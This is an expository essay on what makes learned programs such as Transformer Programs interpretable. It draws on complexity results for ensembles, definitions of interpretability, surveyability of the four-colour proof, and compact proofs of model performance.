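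### Small models that share inputs

The shortcut for sums requires each part to have its own input. In an ensemble, several models vote on the answer, and they may all use the same inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, showed that all the questions in the table are intractable for ensembles of decision trees or of weighted sums, even when each member is no larger than a fixed size.

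Checking whether a set of facts fixes the answer is intractable even for an ensemble of two weighted sums. Suppose, for example, that four yes-or-no inputs have weights of 3, 5, 6 and 9, and that each "yes" adds its weight to a total. One model outputs yes if the total is at least 17, and the other outputs yes if it is at most 17. The ensemble outputs yes only if both models do, so the total must be exactly 17.

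Each model is easy to understand. But they agree only if the total is exactly 17, and the only way to get that is 3 + 5 + 9. If the target were 16, they would never agree, and the ensemble would output no for every input. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether some of the weights add up to the target. This is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Bassan and colleagues used it in their proof.

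The reader can't consider each model separately here, because changing a shared input from "no" to "yes" makes one model more likely to vote yes and the other less likely. If the models had separate inputs, the reader could find the best case for each and combine them.

With decision trees, by contrast, most of the questions become tractable if the number of trees is fixed, although finding the smallest sufficient reason does not. The work grows roughly as $m^k$ for *k* trees with *m* end points each. Three trees with 100 end points each have a million combinations, while 100 trees with three each have about 5 × 10^47, even though both ensembles have 300 end points in total.

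For this reason, Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if people will need explanations. Someone who judged the ensembles by how easy a single tree is to read would choose the shallow ones. The same problem may affect programs made of many simple feature functions, since many of those functions read the same tokens.

None of these proofs covers Transformer Programs. A question about the original string can't be treated as a question about a sum with separate inputs, because one token may affect dozens of features, though a question about the features themselves might be. The analysis fits the forests in LeaPR models more closely. With 500 trees, a method whose work grows as $m^{500}$ is useless even if each tree has only two end points.

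### Hard in the worst case

A question is called intractable when no method answers it quickly for every model of a given type, though it may still be easy for a particular model. In the ensemble with weights of 3, 5, 6 and 9, no total can exceed 23, so a computer can keep a list of reachable totals that never has more than 24 entries. Even with many more inputs, small whole-number weights would keep the list short. Subset-sum problems are hard when the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may miss the properties that make real models easier or harder to interpret.

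The results also describe how the work grows with size, so they have little bearing on small models. Lee and colleagues could run their histogram programs on every possible input, so they could find every input the programs get wrong. Checking every input becomes impractical for longer inputs or larger vocabularies, but a program can be far too complicated for a person to follow and still small enough for a computer to check completely.

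Even when a computer can answer a question quickly, the answer can be too long to help a person much. For a sum with a thousand features, a computer could quickly find that the smallest sufficient reason for a decision contains 400 facts. That would be correct, but a person would learn little from it about why the model made the decision.

Conversely, a person who understands the algorithm may be able to answer a question that is hard in general, as with the five-line RASP program for reversing strings. A general search method can't rely on such an insight because it must also work for programs that have no simple explanation. Barceló and colleagues say that most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement. They present their results as a comparison between a formal notion and common beliefs about which models people can understand, and don't claim that computational complexity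 is the right definition.

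## What should interpretability require?

Whether a program made of readable functions counts as interpretable depends on what the word requires. Researchers have proposed at least six answers:

- A person can grasp the whole model.
- A person can explain every part and every connection.
- A reader can predict what the model will do on new inputs.
- The explanation supports a proof about the model's behaviour.
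- The model obeys constraints from the field where people use it.
- The requirement varies with the purpose.

### The whole and the parts

Lipton counts Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, the developers of LIME, among those who want a model that a person can grasp as a whole. In 2016, Ribeiro's group asked for models that one can readily show to a user in pictures or text. Someone who grasps a whole model can answer questions that nobody anticipated, as a reader of the five-line program for reversing strings can. But Lipton points out that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. He also notes that people aren't transparent in this sense.

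Tull and colleagues require only that every variable and process have a human meaning. This often lets a reader find the cause of a fault without studying everything else. However, a table of every input and its answer would also meet this requirement.

Some notation shows how far apart these two requirements are. Let *P* be the program and *B* the length of the longest description a person can hold in mind. Grasping the whole requires a description *D* such that

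$$|D|\le B\quad\text{and}\quad D(x)=P(x)\ \text{for every input }x$$

where |*D*| is the description's length. To be faithful, *D* must also follow the same steps as *P*.

Explaining the parts requires a separate description for each of the *n* parts and *m* connections, none longer than some limit *b*. Joined together, these have a length of at most (*n* + *m*)*b*. Readable parts therefore guarantee a graspable whole only if

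$$(n+m)\,b\le B$$

The programs for ranking symbols have 64 attention heads and 32 feed-forward components. If each head reads three variables and each feed-forward component reads two, there are 64 × 3 + 32 × 2 = 256 connections. A description with one sentence for each part and connection would have 352 sentences, not counting the classifier. A person could read that in about an hour, but could hardly keep it all in mind.

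Some of those sentences would also be hard to write. If each head reads three values from the layer below, a fourth-layer head depends on up to 3^4 = 81 values from the original input. A short description like "reads the output of head 12" explains the connection only to someone who already understands head 12.

### Prediction, constraints and purpose

Most of the experiments with people tested understanding by asking for predictions. A wrong prediction can expose a false sense of understanding. But people can also learn to predict a model from experience, as those who saw no weights in the study of flat prices may have done, and anyone with a copy of a program can predict its output perfectly by running it. A good test should therefore forbid running the program and include inputs for which the reader's explanation implies a surprising output. Gao and colleagues passed such a test when they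 predicted that their model would close long nested lists incorrectly.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks "interpretable" means different things in different fields, and that a model should obey constraints that are useful to people in the field or reflect what they know. For example, a lender might require that an extra late payment never improve an applicant's credit score.

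For sorting, an obvious constraint is that the output must contain the same digits as the input. Transformer Programs can break it because they choose each digit separately, which is how the sorting program could get six 3s wrong. Someone who started from this constraint would have found the weakness in the design without reading any attention heads. But a constraint covers only one aspect of a model. A program that always output the right digits in the wrong order, for reasons no one could follow, would still satisfy this constraint.

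Lipton thinks anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first define the term. He says people ask for interpretability when accuracy on a test set doesn't capture everything they care about. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but can't easily turn ethics into a number. Someone who only wants confidence that a model is accurate should be satisfied with good enough test results.

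Different purposes call for different explanations. Lipton thinks an explanation for someone contesting a decision should rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and that there should be a way to change the decision if they do. Purposes can also conflict, because a rule that is easy to read can be easier to exploit. The company behind FICO credit scores chose a simple type of model partly because it is interpretable. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's inputs, by asking for a higher credit limit, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

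Letting the purpose decide what interpretability requires is risky because researchers can pick a purpose after they have seen what their model is good for. They could then define interpretability as being able to trace one input, just because their model allows it. Lipton's demand for a definition and evidence guards against this only if researchers choose the definition first.

### Surveying a proof

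Mathematicians and philosophers have had a similar argument about proofs. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. They also showed that it couldn't contain any of them, so no map needs five colours. An attempted proof in 1879 had only four cases to check, but Appel and Haken's had more than a thousand, and they needed a computer to check them.

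The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. On the traditional view, as *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes it, proofs are surveyable and give certain knowledge that doesn't depend on experience, which is why they convince people who understand them. According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), Tymoczko accepted that the new proof was convincing and that one could write it in formal logic, but no person could survey it in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to rely on a machine, which he compared to relying on an experiment.

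Secco and Pereira describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a proof that a reader can't follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long calculations always rest partly on experience, even when people do them by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem partly from experience, but thought a computer's report could deserve more trust than a person's. Appel recalled that in one early audience, people over forty didn't believe a proof by computer could be correct, while people under forty didn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations could be.

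Tymoczko caused part of the trouble by using "survey" both for taking in a proof at a glance and for checking it step by step. In *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, Bassler (2006) suggested distinguishing local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify the steps by following rules, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem.

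The four-colour proof seems to be globally surveyable but not locally. Its strategy fits in a paragraph, but no one can check every case by hand. A long Transformer Program is the reverse, since a patient person can check what every function does but may not see why the functions together sort a string.

Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024) adds a middle level, at which a person grasps several elementary steps as a group. This idea is useful for programs, such as the toy program that recalls which number followed a letter, where the two heads make sense only as a pair. Someone who could divide a 2,000-line program into twenty such groups, even without being able to state the whole algorithm, would understand much more than someone who could explain 96 components one by one.

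Unlike a proof, a trained program doesn't come with a theorem stating what its steps are supposed to establish. The obvious candidate, such as "this program sorts every string", may be false. Checking each line confirms what the program computes, but not that it does its task. The reader still has to state a claim and prove it, perhaps by running the program on every permitted input. That would be a proof by cases, much like Appel and Haken's, and it may explain just as little about why the claim is true.

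Teller's reply offers little support for calling a long program interpretable. Although a proof may be valid even if nobody can follow it, having all the steps of a program doesn't make it interpretable if nobody can follow them.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Running a model on every input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but a shorter proof usually requires some. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this to test explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models each had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and they averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

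They found that the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down. It then copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, nearly 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the input is 10, 20, 50, 30, so the right answer is 50. The model gives its answer from the last position, so the proof treats the 30 separately, which leaves 10 and 20 as possible distractions. Because the output is an average, a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone. So if the model is right on every input that ends in 30 and otherwise contains only 50s and 10s, or only 50s and 20s, it must be right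 on this one too. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64^3 instead of 64^4.

A third proof uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst about them. A fourth also avoids multiplying out the matrices that determine attention. The table shows averages over all the models, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two:

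| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Check one distracting number at a time | 95.31 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Also estimate attention errors cheaply | 31.6 | 2^21 | 2^12 |

The unexplained dimensions are the values that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to measure to describe the model fully. The second proof uses about one four-millionth as many operations as the first and still guarantees over 95 per cent accuracy. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to count an input as an error unless it can show that the model gets that input right.

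How much the guarantee falls depends partly on how well the proof handles shared inputs. Suppose one part of a model contributes *k* and another contributes −*k*, where *k* lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that minimises each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. Moving the shared part of one contribution into the other before finding the minimum fixes this. Without this step, the third proof guarantees 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2.

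The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally higher for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it.

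### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify unexplained errors as the main obstacle to short proofs. The attention scores in their models come from multiplying four matrices. Most of each matrix's effect follows a simple pattern, but when they subtracted these patterns, each matrix left a small remainder that looked like noise. The important question is how much the product of the four remainders can change one score relative to another. For one of the models, they found these limits:

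| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and measure the change directly | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most each remainder can stretch a vector, then multiply | 43 |
| Do the same with a cheaper measure of each remainder's size | 2,732 |

In the third row, the four remainders can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, or about 30 in total. The total gets that high only if each matrix's output points in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. That doesn't happen in the trained model, but we can't rule it out in a proof without a reason.

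On the same scale, the model's score for each number is about 7 points higher than for the number below it. A change of 1.85 is too small to reverse the order of any two numbers, but 10.7 could reverse neighbours and 43 could reverse numbers up to six apart. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440 points, so with a limit of 2,732, a proof can't even establish that the model attends more to 63 than to 0. Gross and colleagues later found a method that takes little compute and lowers the limit to 5.67, but they suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

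Transformer Programs avoid this problem as long as the reader uses the exact code, because a predicate either matches or doesn't. The problem returns when the reader replaces functions with rough labels such as "the previous word is a preposition". If each of *n* labels is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, then

$$\text{share of inputs on which all labels are right}\ \ge\ 1-n\varepsilon$$

If ten labels are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the reader can be sure only that all ten are right on at least half of the inputs. With twenty such labels, there may be no input on which all of them are right. All twenty could still be right on 95 per cent of inputs if they fail on the same ones, but the reader would have to know how the errors overlap to conclude this.

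A short proof is the most demanding test of an explanation, since it has to cover every input and allow for everything left unexplained. But this test has worked only on very simple models so far. Gross and colleagues studied models without feed-forward layers, and they say their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the models. A proof also covers only what someone can state formally. It is easy to state formally that a model finds the largest number, but nobody has a formal definition of a correctly labelled name in a news report.

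### One program, five tests

The 300-line Sort program that Friedman and colleagues examined shows how these requirements can conflict. It sorts up to six digits, each between 0 and 4.

| What the reader tries to do | What this tests | Can they do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one input | Explaining parts and connections | Yes. A debugger shows every intermediate value. |
| Locate an error | Explaining parts and connections | Partly. The class scores show which features favoured the wrong digit, but there may be no single function to blame. |
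| Predict new cases | Prediction | Partly. The reader can predict what one head will find, but not how the whole sum will turn out. |
| Verify a bounded domain | Proof | Yes, with a computer. There are only 19,530 possible inputs. |
| State the algorithm | Grasping the whole | Not so far. Friedman and colleagues describe a variety of heuristics. |

The program does best on the tests that need the least understanding. Tracing an input takes more patience than understanding, and a computer can check all 19,530 inputs without anyone reading the code. The reader has the most trouble with prediction and with stating the algorithm, because both depend on knowing how the functions work together.

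The toy program with two heads does much better. Its algorithm fits in a sentence, and a reader can use it to predict cases that the task description doesn't cover. In "a1a2a", for example, both 1 and 2 follow an "a", and the second head copies from the closest match, so the program should output 2. With four letters, four numbers and at most nine symbols, there are fewer than 280,000 possible inputs, so checking them all would also be easy. Both programs came from the same training method and consist of the same kinds of parts, so "made of interpretable functions" doesn't distinguish them.

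It is also hard to check a claim about which algorithm a model uses, because different algorithms can give the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers from each program, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. A reader who described a sorting model as a counting model would predict nearly all its answers correctly and still be wrong about how it works.

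Sun and Toneva could often tell such models apart by comparing their internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Someone who already understood one model could use this method to find out whether another works the same way. But the method doesn't explain either model. Sun and Toneva also say the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

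### Understanding with a tool

Friedman and colleagues call the programs interpretable partly because people can examine them with a debugger. Requiring a person to hold the entire program in mind seems too strict, since a mathematician can understand a proof even if she needed paper to work through it. It seems fairer to say that the debugger has helped readers understand the program if, after closing it, they can predict the program's answer to a new string. Readers who still have to run the program for each string have only learned some of its outputs.

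The debugger leaves the interpretation to the person, but an AI system could do that too. Suppose it reads 2,000 lines of code and reports that the program ranks symbols correctly unless three of them tie. If the report is true, the person has learned something useful but may not understand the program any better. In a similar example from Lipton, a student asks her supervisor where to submit a paper. If the supervisor only names a conference, the advice may be excellent, but the student can't combine it with what she already knows.

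Lipton also warns that explanations can be plausible without being faithful. He describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model learns to explain them as people would. Nothing in the second model's training ensures that its explanations match the reasons for the first model's choices. An AI system that describes a program in prose could also give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

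This matters less if the report comes with something the person can check. They can confirm a counterexample by running the program once, check a claim about a small set of inputs by running it on each one, and check a formal proof with a simple proof checker. Appel defended the four-colour proof similarly. Secco and Pereira quote his suggestion that a worried reader could write their own program and repeat the calculations, which he thought less error-prone than doing similar work by hand.

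A person who only checks the report learns that it is right, and whether that is enough depends on the purpose. A company that needs to know whether a program ever breaks a certain rule may not care whether anyone understands the proof. Someone who wants to repair the program, or judge whether it will still work on a new type of input, usually needs to know why it behaves as it does.

But even tools that only check steps can lead to understanding. In 2005, researchers completed a version of the proof of the four-colour theorem in which a computer checks every logical step. They mainly wanted to test the software, but writing out each step also gave them new insight into the proof's structure.

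### Two remedies for complicated programs

Friedman and colleagues left two remedies to future work: analysing complicated programs automatically, and training that favours more interpretable ones.

Automatic analysis could remove functions that never affect an answer, group related functions, and search for a shorter program that does the same thing. Huang and colleagues' pruning, Lee and colleagues' solver and Jiang and colleagues' shortening of C-RASP programs each do part of this already, though mostly for other types of program. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because it changes only the description, not the model. For the same reason, it can't help much if the mechanism really is complicated.

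Training could instead produce a simpler mechanism. One could add a penalty for complexity to the average error that the existing method minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\Phi)}\big[\,\text{error}(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)\,\big]$$

Here θ is a program, Φ stands for the learned scores that make some programs more likely than others, *C* measures complexity, and λ determines how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Setting λ = 0 gives the existing method.

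The hard part is choosing *C*. If it counts lines of code, training could move the complexity into the classifier's weights, which it doesn't count. If it counts only the branches in each predicate, training could produce more heads, each very simple. A better measure might count the functions that affect the answer and the connections between them.

Even with a good measure, training may not find the simpler program. It missed the short program for reversing strings, even though that program makes fewer errors than the long one it found. A penalty would favor the short program without making it easier to find. It might work better to train a large program first and then raise λ gradually, so that training removes functions from a program that already works.
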